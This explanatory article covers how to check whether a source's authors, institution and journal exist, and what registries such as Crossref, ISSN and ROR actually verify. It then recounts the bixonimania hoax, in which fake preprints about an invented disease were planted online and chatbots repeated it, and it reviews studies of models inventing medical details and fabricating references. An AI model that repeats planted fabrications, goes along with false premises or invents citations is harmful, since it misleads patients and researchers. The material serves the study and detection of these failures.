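# Checking That a Source's Authors, Institution and Journal Exist Before Trusting It

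## What can be checked about a source, and where

Checking a source means finding out whether the people and organisations named in it exist, whether it comes from them, and whether their record gives reason to trust it. Librarians, editors and fact-checkers have long done this by hand. AI assistants, which use language models to answer questions and often cite papers and web pages, now need to do some of this checking too. Most of the databases a librarian would consult are free to search and open to programs, so an assistant with web access could also use them.

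The first page of a journal article, such as a trial of a blood-pressure drug, gives a title, an author's name, a university and a journal, usually with a few identifiers in small print. These details amount to four claims: that the work exists as a publication, that this person wrote it, that she works at this university, and that this journal accepted it. A reader who knows no pharmacology and can't judge the trial's statistics can still check these claims and find out whether the university is real.

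### Four checks

An *existence check* is a search for a named author, institution, journal or paper in records independent of the source. An *identity check* establishes whether the source belongs to the person, institution or journal it names. A *reputation check* is a search for evidence that an existing author, institution or journal is reliable or unreliable. A *support check* means reading a real source to see whether it backs the statement it is cited for.

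A source can pass one of these checks and still fail the next. Suppose an assistant finds the trial's author, a cardiologist, on a hospital's staff page, and finds the university and the journal in the relevant databases. Someone could still have put her name on a text she has never seen. Even if she confirms from her university email address that she wrote it, the journal might print whatever its authors pay for. And even if the journal reviews papers carefully, the assistant would be wrong to cite the article as proof that the drug prevents strokes if the trial only measured blood pressure for eight weeks and did not track strokes.

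The checks also differ in how much work they take. Confirming that a source exists takes a database query. Confirming identity often takes a second, independent record or a message to a person, and confirming that the source supports a claim takes reading it. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, notes that when software verifies references, a database match shows that a paper is real but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

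### Papers: the DOI

A registry is a database that records identifiers and descriptions of papers, journals, people or institutions. The main identifier for papers is the DOI, which is permanent and which a publisher or archive registers through an agency. Most journal publishers use Crossref, while DataCite serves mainly data repositories and other archives. Each agency's members supply the title, authors, funding, references and later corrections, and anyone can search these records, as Crossref's *Why metadata matters for research integrity* (2026) explains.

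Entering a DOI in a browser leads to whatever web address the member has given, while looking it up in the agency's database returns the description the member has filed. The description is more useful for an existence check, because a made-up reference can carry a real DOI that belongs to an unrelated paper. The assistant has to compare the reference's title, author, year and journal with the description, as well as check that the DOI works.

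A full match shows only that a member organisation registered the item and so, under Crossref's draft Member Practices of 2026, claimed responsibility for the journal and for looking after its contents. Crossref doesn't assess those contents. It checks new members for eligibility, sanctions, earlier expulsion and false statements in the application. According to Crossref's *ISR part two*, it admitted 2,322 members in the year to October 2022 and declined 39 applications, 34 of them in effect from one organisation it had already expelled. Crossref's *ISR part four* explains that the barrier is deliberately low because the organisation wants to capture as much of the scholarly record as it can and to encourage good practice among those who join. Volume is also a factor, since members register about 37,000 records a day by Crossref's count.

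Nobody at the agency confirms that an author exists before the record goes live. According to the draft rules, Crossref sometimes hears afterward from outsiders that a publication's authors or editors are invented, or are real people with no connection to the work, and passes the report to the member. Archives that register through DataCite often let users type in their own descriptions, so real DOIs can end up on fake records.

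Crossref's *Integrity of the scholarly record (ISR)* warns that a DOI record does not signal quality, but suggests that a rich record, with funders, affiliations and links to data, can serve as evidence of integrity. Such a record is some evidence, but the publisher fills in those fields too, so they help most when another party can confirm them, as a funder can confirm a grant.

### Journals: the ISSN and DOAJ

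An ISSN is an eight-character number that identifies a journal or other serial. Newspapers, blogs and databases can have one too. National centres assign ISSNs, and the ISSN International Centre in Paris covers countries without a national centre. The register held 2,442,601 confirmed numbers at the end of 2025, according to the Centre's *2025 Activity Report* (2026).

The last character of an ISSN is a check digit, calculated from the first seven digits. These are multiplied by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn, and the products are added together. The check digit is the smallest number that brings this sum to a multiple of 11, with X standing for 10. For 0317-8471, the sum is 120 and the next multiple of 11 is 121, so the check digit is 1. A program can reject most mistyped numbers this way without looking them up, but anyone can use the same calculation to make up a number that passes.

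A genuine ISSN is cheap to get. In its *Guidelines for publishers* (2020), the ISSN International Centre sets a fee of 25 to 50 euros and asks an online journal for a web address, a publisher's name and postal address, and a first issue of at least five articles. The Centre may refuse or revoke a number if the publisher has given misleading information about matters such as the editorial board. In 2025 it handled 4,166 requests for new numbers and granted 3,481, some of them provisionally. The other 685 were incomplete, rejected or pending. The Centre suspects that publications written wholly or partly with AI account for some of the recent growth.

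An ISSN shows that a serial under this title came to a librarian's attention. The ISSN International Centre's *What is an ISSN?* states that the number guarantees neither the quality nor the validity of the contents, and the *ISSN brochure* adds that it confers no exclusive right to a title. The lookup is still worth making, because the number may be fake or belong to another serial. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for editors and publishers, tells researchers to check for both, and the ISSN International Centre's *The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) stresses the crucial role of ISSN* (2020) repeats this advice. A free entry such as the ISSN Portal's *ISSN Record 2520-2006* gives the title, medium, country and status, which is enough to expose a borrowed number under a different name, but not a website that has copied both the number and the name. Crossref can't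 identify the rightful owner either, since its draft rules state that there is no way to confirm who definitively owns a title.

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) admits free-to-read journals after review and removes those that break its rules, so a listing is a modest check on a journal's reputation. DOAJ's *Annual Highlights* (2025) report 8,298 applications in 2024 and 1,901 acceptances, or 22.9%. Its staff also carried out 473 investigations of suspicious journals, and 70% of these led to a bar of at least a year. A listing shows that a journal passed a selective review, which a DOI can't show, although a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the reviewers pick the right journals.

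### People, institutions and indexes

An ORCID iD is a sixteen-character identifier that researchers register for themselves. Having one shows only that somebody opened an account. Much of a typical record is self-asserted, meaning that its owner entered it and nobody else confirmed it, although universities, publishers and other member organisations can add entries that they vouch for.

The Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of research institutions with identifiers, puts more work into each entry. Anyone may propose an institution, but central curators decide whether to add it, according to ROR's *Requesting registry updates*. Under the procedure described in ROR's *Journey of a curation request* (2025), scripts look for duplicates and for papers that give the institution as an affiliation, and then a person reviews the case. The curators want several publications by several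 people, and they decline a request that rests only on self-published research. These checks stop a casual invention, but they fall short of an inspection because the affiliations in those papers are themselves statements by authors. ROR (2020) also states that inclusion implies nothing about reputation or the quality of research.

Indexes gather records from many places so that people can search them together. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do this largely by machine and cover a very wide range of sources. PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, is narrower. Its core consists of journals that the library has selected, though it also holds papers that authors deposited to satisfy their funders. Tay warns that if an index such as OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar takes in fake papers, any tool that uses the index to confirm that a paper exists will accept them too.

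Agreement between databases can also mislead, because some of them share data. ROR lists ORCID, Crossref, DataCite, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and DOAJ among the systems that use its data, and OpenAlex draws heavily on Crossref. If an assistant finds the same affiliation in three of them, all three records may come from a single entry.

### Outside research

Universities, companies and websites have their own registries. Governments or recognised agencies accredit universities country by country, so no worldwide list of accredited universities has legal force. The US Department of Education publishes a database for the United States, and the International Association of Universities compiles a world list from national authorities. These lists show whether an institution may award degrees, which ROR does not cover. The accreditor needs checking too, because sellers of fake degrees also set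 up fake accreditors.

A company register shows that somebody filed the papers to form a company, and when. Registrars differ in how thoroughly they check these filings. The United Kingdom's Companies House, for example, began requiring company directors to verify their identity only in November 2025.

A public lookup gives the registration date of a website's domain name. The registry's system generates that date, so the owner can't enter an earlier one. If a journal advertises thirty volumes but its domain is four months old, the discrepancy needs explaining. An old date is less reassuring, because the domain may have changed owners since then. The lookup usually doesn't show the owner's name.

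| Identifier or listing | Issuer | What the issuer verifies | What remains self-asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI for a journal article | Crossref, through publishers | The publisher's eligibility for membership | Title, authors, affiliations, references, funding |
| DOI for a dataset or other deposit | DataCite, through archives | The archive's membership; rules for deposits vary by archive | Title, authors, affiliations, description |
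| ISSN | National centres and the ISSN International Centre | That a serial with this title exists or is about to appear | Peer review, editorial board, ownership of the title |
| ORCID iD | ORCID | Control of an account | Name, and any job or paper the owner typed in |
| ROR ID | ROR | Use of the name by several people in several publications | The affiliations in those publications |
| DOAJ listing | DOAJ | The journal's stated policies and practices, on application | Day-to-day conduct between reviews |
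| PubMed number | US National Library of Medicine | The journal's selection, or the paper's deposit in an archive | Authors' names and affiliations |
| Domain name | Domain registries | The registration date | The owner's identity, where visible |

### Why absence is weak evidence

A failed lookup often reflects the registry's limited coverage rather than an invented source. DOAJ leaves out subscription journals by design, and ROR leaves out university departments and one-person institutes. Coverage also varies by region. Florath (2026), in *Aletheia-Probe*, describes a tool that looks journals up in many lists at once, and expects it to miss more of the legitimate local-language journals from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. The tool reports such journals as "unknown". The gaps are closing slowly. According to ROR's *Strengthening commitment to POSI*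 (2026), the registry is still adding institutions from regions that research databases have neglected, and Knowledgespeak reports that the number of Africa-based journals in DOAJ more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

New journals and institutions are missing from databases for a while, and others are listed under another name. "J. Comput. Sci." and "Journal of Computer Science" may be the same journal, and some databases store the ISSN without its hyphen. ROR (2026) has logged hundreds of requests to add organisations that were already in its registry, so even people who knew an institution well enough to propose it had failed to find it.

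In a small test, Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a verifier, which flagged seven as suspicious. All seven papers were real. Some records lacked a DOI, some gave the title of a different version, and one was missing a word from its title.

The chance that a flag is correct depends on how many references cite works that do not exist. Suppose a checker catches every such fabricated reference and wrongly flags 7% of genuine ones. If one reference in a hundred is fabricated, only about one flag in eight is correct. If one in four is fabricated, more than four flags in five are correct. The 7% comes from a single small sample, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

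A DOI with no record at any agency is either a typing error or an invention, because every DOI has to be registered. A dead link is a much weaker sign that a source is invented. infoDOCKET's *Crossref Asks, "What Do We Know About DOIs?"* (2024) quotes a Crossref study in which just under 3 DOIs in 100 failed to lead anywhere, and some working DOIs now lead to a spam company's page because the original domain lapsed.

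### Answering from training and looking things up

An assistant can check whether a source exists only if it uses retrieval, which means fetching documents at the time of the question. Without retrieval, it answers only from patterns its model learned from text before release. A journal's name may fit those patterns because it appeared often in the training text, or because it resembles names that did. When asked for references, a model without retrieval tends to generate plausible ones.

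Retrieval can stop a model from citing papers that the search didn't return, particularly when ordinary code checks the result. In the design Tay describes, the system fetches records from an index and labels each one, the model drafts an answer using the labels as citations, and a script confirms that every label matches a fetched record. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.

The script confirms only that the record came from the index. The assistant hasn't checked the author, the university or the journal, and the model may still misread the paper. Fetching a web page gives even less assurance, because the page is the source being checked. Checking that they exist requires a second lookup, in a record that the page's owner didn't write.

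## Bixonimania: an invented disease from a nonexistent university

In spring 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put texts about it online to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Several did. Two of the texts were research papers whose authors, university and funders were fake, so an assistant had many ways to discover that the papers were fake too.

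### The planted texts

Osmanovic Thunström explains her motive in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* (2026). While lecturing to students, mostly in medicine and psychology, she found that few knew where language models get their training text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007. She wanted an example that students could follow from a first casual mention to a chatbot's answer. She attached a university and a named researcher to the disease because she expected AI systems to rank universities highly as sources and to rank people above companies.

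She began with two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024, according to the newsletter aicentral, in *Bixonimania*. They described a darkening of the skin around the eyes caused by blue light. Two preprints, papers posted online before peer review, followed. The server Preprints.org received the first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. It describes software that recognises the disease from pink eyelids with 92% accuracy, and puts the disease's frequency at 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May, two days after submission. It reports a randomised trial in which one group spent up to twelve hours a day near a blue lamp for four weeks.

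Both preprints list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic as lead author, a name that Osmanovic Thunström translates as "the Lying Loser". His listed employer is Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists. The listed funders are the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery" and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The first preprint also thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

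Most of these jokes come late in the text. The first preprint's title and abstract contain no admission that it is fake. The sentence "this entire paper is made up" appears in the results, straight after the 92%, and the conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The second preprint describes its participants as "made-up individuals" in the section on study design. Its abstract mentions Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, which a reader who knows some dermatology could spot as false because the real scale runs from I to VI. Both abstracts also place blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

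Osmanovic Thunström expected that if the word eventually surfaced in chatbots, it would be because of the blog posts. She didn't expect the preprints to get through, and thought the experiment would show that some kind of filter existed. She says she consulted physicians and patients beforehand to keep the hoax as harmless as possible.

### What the chatbots answered

Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* takes these answers from a feature in *Nature* and dates them to April 2024. Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* adds that Gemini advised seeing an ophthalmologist and that Perplexity, a search assistant, told one user that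 90,000 people worldwide had the disease.

Some of the questions named bixonimania and others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. A chatbot given the name can just repeat it, but one that produces the name from symptoms must have got it from somewhere else. Osmanovic Thunström started with symptoms. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and it arrived at bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. So a patient with pink eyelids would probably have received several sensible suggestions first.

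Some later retellings exaggerated the episode. Nurse.org claimed in a headline that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but the article gives no count of such answers. aicentral traces a viral claim of 40 million diagnoses to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day, a figure unrelated to bixonimania.

### Retrieval or training

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, but the dates suggest that the first answers didn't come from it. Companies usually stop collecting a model's training text months before they release the model, so a text from March or late April 2024 could hardly have been in a chatbot's training data by the end of April. Copilot and Gemini could have found it within days, because both could use a search engine and search engines index new pages quickly.

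The dates also limit which texts the chatbots could have found. The second preprint went online in May, too late for any April answer. The first went online on 26 April, so any earlier answer must have come from the blog posts, if it came from a source at all. Later April answers could have come from either the blog posts or the first preprint, but *Smithsonian* doesn't give the day of each answer.

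Perplexity's answer of 90,000 is the easiest to trace. The figure is too specific to be a lucky guess and almost certainly comes from the first preprint's rate of 1 in 90,000. Perplexity may have wrongly reported part of the rate as a total. It may also have correctly multiplied the rate by the world's 2024 population of about 8.1 billion, which gives about 90,000 people.

Copilot's answer is much weaker evidence. The full answer began "Bixonimania is indeed", which sounds like a reply to someone who had just mentioned the disease. A model could write that sentence about any disease-like word without having seen any text about it. By 2025 newer models could also have learned the word in training, and nobody can tell from the published answers which happened.

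### From the preprint to a medical journal

On 27 November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in which Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, three dermatologists at a medical institute in Mullana, India, studied 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes. They report that patients with more severe dark circles spent more hours at screens. In discussing this result, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and say that research on the mechanism is underway. They cite the second preprint for this, and their reference list gives its full title, including the words "r-BS design".

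A narrow support check would have passed most of that sentence, since the preprint does link bixonimania to blue light. It would have flagged only the end, because the preprint calls for further research but doesn't mention any in progress. Anyone who opened the preprint to check would also have read about its made-up participants, so probably none of the authors, reviewers or editors read it.

The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication and, according to aicentral, after *Nature* contacted it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the decision. It doesn't identify the other two references. One may be the article's reference for an eyelid sign of Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, because it leads to a review about the concept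 of stress.

Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its feature. It gave the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content" in a notice titled *Withdrawn: Bixonimania*. The server has also taken down the first preprint. For nearly two years before the withdrawal, anyone who looked up the trial found an ordinary record whose only warning was the standard label that it had not been peer-reviewed.

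Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* article made chatbots more confident about the disease, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. This is plausible for any system that ranks journals above preprints, but she offers no before-and-after comparison.

### Which checks would have caught it

Looking up the preprints would not have exposed them as fake, because each had a DOI and a page on a genuine server. Checking the server's reputation would have shown that the preprints were not peer reviewed. That is a good reason to give a medical claim less weight, but it is equally true of many sound preprints.

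Looking up the institution was the best of the quick checks. Neither ROR nor the US Department of Education's database should contain an Asteria Horizon University. Its absence would be stronger evidence than usual, because a Californian university with its own ethics board and several medical researchers would normally appear in both. The university's stated city isn't on the map either. The first preprint spells the name both "Asteria" and "Austeria", so a program would need to search for both spellings, or it might treat a failed search as the result of a typo.

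An ordinary web search would have been a poor substitute, because in the summer of 2024 it would probably have led back to the preprints. An assistant that treats any search result as confirmation would then have taken the hoax itself as evidence that the university existed.

An author search would have been less decisive. Every researcher has a first paper, so a lack of earlier publications is weak evidence that an author is invented. Four authors with doctorates and no publications between them, all at a university with no record of existing, would be much more suspicious. But this check became less reliable over time. From May 2024, a search for Izgubljenovic would have returned two papers that appeared to support each other, and from November it would also have returned a citation in a medical journal. Indexes that build author profiles automatically from DOI records may well have created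 one for him.

Looking up the disease would have helped at first. Medical vocabularies and lists of rare diseases had no entry for it, and the name is odd, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. But new diseases are also missing from such lists, and after November 2024 a full-text search of the medical literature would have found the *Cureus* article. Checking the preprints' references would have worked better. The references include papers on bixonimania dated 2022 and 2023, before Osmanovic Thunström had invented it, and a search would not have found those papers.

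Reading the full text immediately shows that the paper is fake, with no need for a database. But an assistant often works from a title, an abstract and a few extracted lines. With only the first preprint's abstract, it would have had to notice that the wavelengths were wrong. Fetching the whole paper before repeating a medical claim from an unknown source takes only a few seconds.

Most of these checks would not have worked for answers that relied only on the blog posts. The first preprint's reference list links to a Medium account called "gptmanuscript", and Medium lets anyone publish. An assistant could still have told the user that its only source for the disease was an unidentified blogger.

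### The limits of a single invented word

The experiment shows that fake medical texts with absurd details could reach users of several major chatbots. It can't show how often this happened, because Osmanovic Thunström tested only one invented word, and the published accounts quote a few answers without giving the number of questions she asked or the share of answers that rejected the disease. The companies have since replaced all the models involved.

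The experiment also lacked a control. She could have invented a second disease, published nothing about it, and asked the chatbots about both. If they had described the unpublished disease just as readily, the blog posts and preprints would not have been the cause. Without that comparison, answers to questions that named bixonimania could reflect either the planted texts or a general tendency to accept the user's premise.

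A fair repeat of the test on the models of late 2026 would need new invented words, because bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article and a good deal of press coverage, all of which describes the hoax. A chatbot that correctly calls the disease fake may have checked the source, or it may just have found the debunking.

### Controlled tests with invented medical terms

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran similar tests, but they put the invented detail in the question instead of planting web pages. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave several models short patient cases, each containing a fabricated medical detail. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the detail, but not if it questioned the detail or left it alone.

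Omar and colleagues found error rates between 50% and 82%, depending on the model and the settings. When they added a cautionary instruction meant to reduce these errors, the average rate across all models fell from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, made no significant difference. Models made slightly more errors on shorter cases than on longer ones.

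Later in 2025, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-5, then a new model, in *New Model, Old Risks*. According to a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, also titled *New model, old risks*, GPT-5 elaborated on the invented details in 65% of cases without the cautionary instruction and in 7.67% with it.

| Model | Elaborated on the invented detail, ordinary prompt | With the cautionary instruction |
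|---|---|---|
| Average of all models in the first study | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did somewhat worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one. If the two sets of cases are comparable, the newer model could usually detect that something was wrong with an invented term but didn't act on it unless told to. This is fairly good news for developers, since an instruction is much easier to change than a model's knowledge, but patients don't normally warn a chatbot that part of their question may be false.

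These results also supply part of the control that the bixonimania experiment lacked. Under ordinary prompts, models went along with invented details at least half the time, with no fake paper to mislead them. Copilot might therefore have called the condition "intriguing" even if Osmanovic Thunström had published nothing. The answers to her symptom-only questions and Perplexity's figure of 90,000 remain better evidence that the planted texts had an effect.

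The rates measure only one kind of mistake, accepting an invented term. A model that doubted every unfamiliar term would score 0% but be useless to a doctor asking about a rare, real disease. Judging the cautionary instruction properly would also require knowing how often it makes a model reject genuine terms.

How a text looks also seems to matter. Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* describes a study in which 20 models repeated and embellished false medical information more often when it came as a clinical paper or hospital discharge note than as a social media post. Omar's explanation is that models make more errors when text is written the way a doctor writes. A preprint with an abstract, p-values and a reference list has that look, whoever wrote it.

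Newer work has begun to separate harmless inventions from dangerous ones. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models. Forty-five of the questions deliberately named something that doesn't exist, so any substantive elaboration on it would be wrong. They checked the models' citations in PubMed and Crossref, and sorted the errors by what a clinician acting on them might do. An orthodontist might use a made-up treatment protocol on a patient, which is more dangerous than losing time to a made-up citation.

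## Fabricated references and the programs that look them up

Fabricated references are far more common than invented diseases, and they are easier to count because a program can look up each one in an index of published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 fabricated ones. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and three preprint servers: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences).

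### Separating fabrications from ordinary errors

A program that looks up references also fails to find many genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of them. They then removed entries that weren't academic works and re-read garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched, and they found some of those in Google Scholar. The remainder included misprints and obscure works, so they didn't label any single reference as fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they used the years before it as a baseline and counted only the rise above that level.

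By August 2025 the rise amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The total for 2025 assumes the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues checked one recent paper in ten and scaled up the result. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But the rates are higher in papers whose wording suggests heavy use of a language model, so the models are probably the main cause. The estimate leaves out references that give a real title with the wrong authors or journal.

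Counting individual cases gives much smaller numbers. Tay cites an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers. They checked only references with a PubMed number, so their count probably leaves out many fabricated ones. The trend is similar, with the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rising from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

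Most papers with fabricated references contain only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points over the period Zhao and colleagues studied, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points.

### What models produce without web search

For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They counted an answer as fabricated if its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Mistral's small model Ministral 3B. It was 55.4% across all the models and 35.3% across the five released in 2026.

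Claude Opus 4.8 achieved its low rate partly by declining 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. Declining is sensible for a model that can't look anything up, but only one other model declined more than 3% of the requests.

In fifty of the passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication. Some of those gaps may have no real paper that fits, which would make them harder to fill than ordinary requests. The references that the models fabricated for these passages rarely resembled the published ones, so a blacklist of known fabrications would catch few new ones.

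Even when a model gave a real title and a working identifier, its author list was right only 51.7% of the time, though the journal and year were nearly always right. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the others, so a checker that compares only the title and first author would miss these errors. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every field right in 54.6% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%.

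Models also fabricate references more often when asked for recent literature, probably because their training text mentions a new paper less often than a classic. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references. The fabrication rate was 19 percentage points higher for "recent" works than for "foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse on recent works. Naser also found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. Keeping only those references is easy to apply as a filter, but it would throw out many genuine references to obscure papers.

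### What web search changes

With web search, a model can copy real records, but it may copy them badly. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. With ordinary web search, the model got everything right in 28.2% of cases. It found nothing in 30.1%, chose the wrong paper in 18.6%, and left out authors or other details in 16.4%. In the remaining 6.7% it gave false details, such as made-up page numbers or "Manal Abu Hammad" instead of Ma'mon Abu Hammad.

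So when a program can search, its typical error is a missing, mistaken or misdescribed paper, and it invents papers much less often. Tay's small test also suggests this, since neither of the two academic search tools returned a fabricated reference. But these tools help only if authors use them. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references in papers was still rising in August 2025, when several popular assistants could already search the web.

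### A checking program, step by step

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, built a simple checker and ran it on 17,443 references that four models had generated without search. The program first splits a reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI. It then makes up to three lookups. If the reference includes a DOI, the program asks Crossref for the matching record. It also searches for the title in Semantic Scholar and in Crossref, and takes up to five candidates from each. Every candidate gets a score:

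s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, and v is the similarity of the venue names, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The year term y is 1 for the same year, 0.5 for a difference of one year and 0 otherwise. The program labels a reference "existing" if the best candidate scores 0.85 or more, "unresolved" if it scores at least 0.60 but less than 0.85, and "fabricated" if it scores lower or there is no candidate.

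*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference that shows how this can go wrong. A 2021 conference paper cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane, from the 2019 meeting of IJCAI, a large AI conference. Kenny and Keane did publish a paper there that year, but its title begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning" and continues with a long subtitle.

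Suppose the program's search returns the real paper. The two titles share five words: twin, systems, for, using and CBR. The title measure, t, compares these shared words with the whole cited title. Counting spaces, the shared words have 26 characters and the cited title has 42, so t is 2 × 26 / (26 + 42), or 0.76. The title therefore adds 0.46 to the score, the authors add 0.20 and the year adds 0.15, for a total of 0.81.

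The label then depends on how the database writes the conference's name. If the database abbreviates the name just as the reference does, the venue adds 0.05, and the reference passes as "existing" with a score of 0.86. If the database spells the name out, the venue adds perhaps 0.03, and the reference is "unresolved" with 0.84.

The search might also miss the paper. Xu and colleagues found nothing when they looked for the reference in Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and found the real paper only after a long manual search. If the program's searches returned nothing, it would label a real paper "fabricated".

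Invented references can also end up in the middle category. A title similarity of 0.75 and a matching year are enough for a score of 0.60, even if the authors and venue are wrong. This isn't rare, because models often closely paraphrase real titles. Between 36% and 61% of the references were "unresolved", depending on the model and instructions.

### How far to trust each label

Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 of the labelled references by hand. The precision of a label is the share of references with that label that are labelled correctly.

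| Program's label | References checked | Really existing | Still undecided | Really fabricated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 32 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Unresolved | 35 | 4 | 15 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Fabricated | 33 | 2 | 2 | 29 | 0.88 |

An assistant can rely on the label "existing". Nearly half of the references labeled "unresolved" were fabricated, which is the main reason for that label's low precision, so an assistant should search further rather than treat such a reference as a near match. The label "fabricated" is usually right, but 2 of the 33 references that received it were real papers, so someone should check again before accusing an author.

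These figures come from lists that models wrote, in which fabrications are common. Flags are much less reliable for published papers, as Xu and colleagues found with their checker, CiteVerifier. In a sample of 400 references that it flagged on model-written lists, 392 were fabricated. They then ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences. It flagged 2,530, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking. Only 739, or 29%, were invalid. Another 1,301 were correct references to real papers, and 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources. So an assistant that checks a published paper's references should expect most flags to be false alarms.

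CiteVerifier compares only titles and accepts a reference if the similarity is above 0.9. In a long title, that allows a difference of roughly one or two words. Xu and colleagues chose this threshold because only 0.4% of references from published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of model-written ones. A stricter threshold would flag more misprints, and a looser one would let more paraphrased titles through. Topaz and colleagues also used 0.90, but reviewed every candidate match by hand. Comparing titles cannot catch a reference that pairs a real title with invented co-authors, whatever the threshold, and this was the usual fault in their test.

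Fake records with working DOIs can fool all of these checkers, and so can Google Scholar, which creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found that several papers cite a supposed 2018 paper on hardware security that has no text or publisher's page and is missing from the journal's archive. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries among their unmatched references. A checker should therefore require a record of the work itself, since every citation to it could be a copied mistake.

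### Asking a model to judge references

A simpler approach is to show a reference to a language model and ask whether it is real. Xu and colleagues tried this with 13 models and 100 references, half of them valid. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56%, but only by rejecting nearly every reference, including all 50 invalid ones and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

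Scores this far below chance are hard to explain by ignorance alone. The researchers may have counted unusable answers as errors, or the genuine references may have looked odd. The researchers also turned on web search through another company's interface, which they warn may not activate the developers' own search tools. The test is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant performs when its search works properly.

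Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *CITECHECK*. They had models sort physics references into three groups: correct, real but with wrong details, and invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.1% of the time without web search and 81.6% with it, compared with 64.8% and 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with a system in which a program retrieves the closest real paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 only compares it with the reference and gives a score, and fixed cut-offs turn the score into a label. The references were easier than most, since 85% of the original papers were on arXiv.

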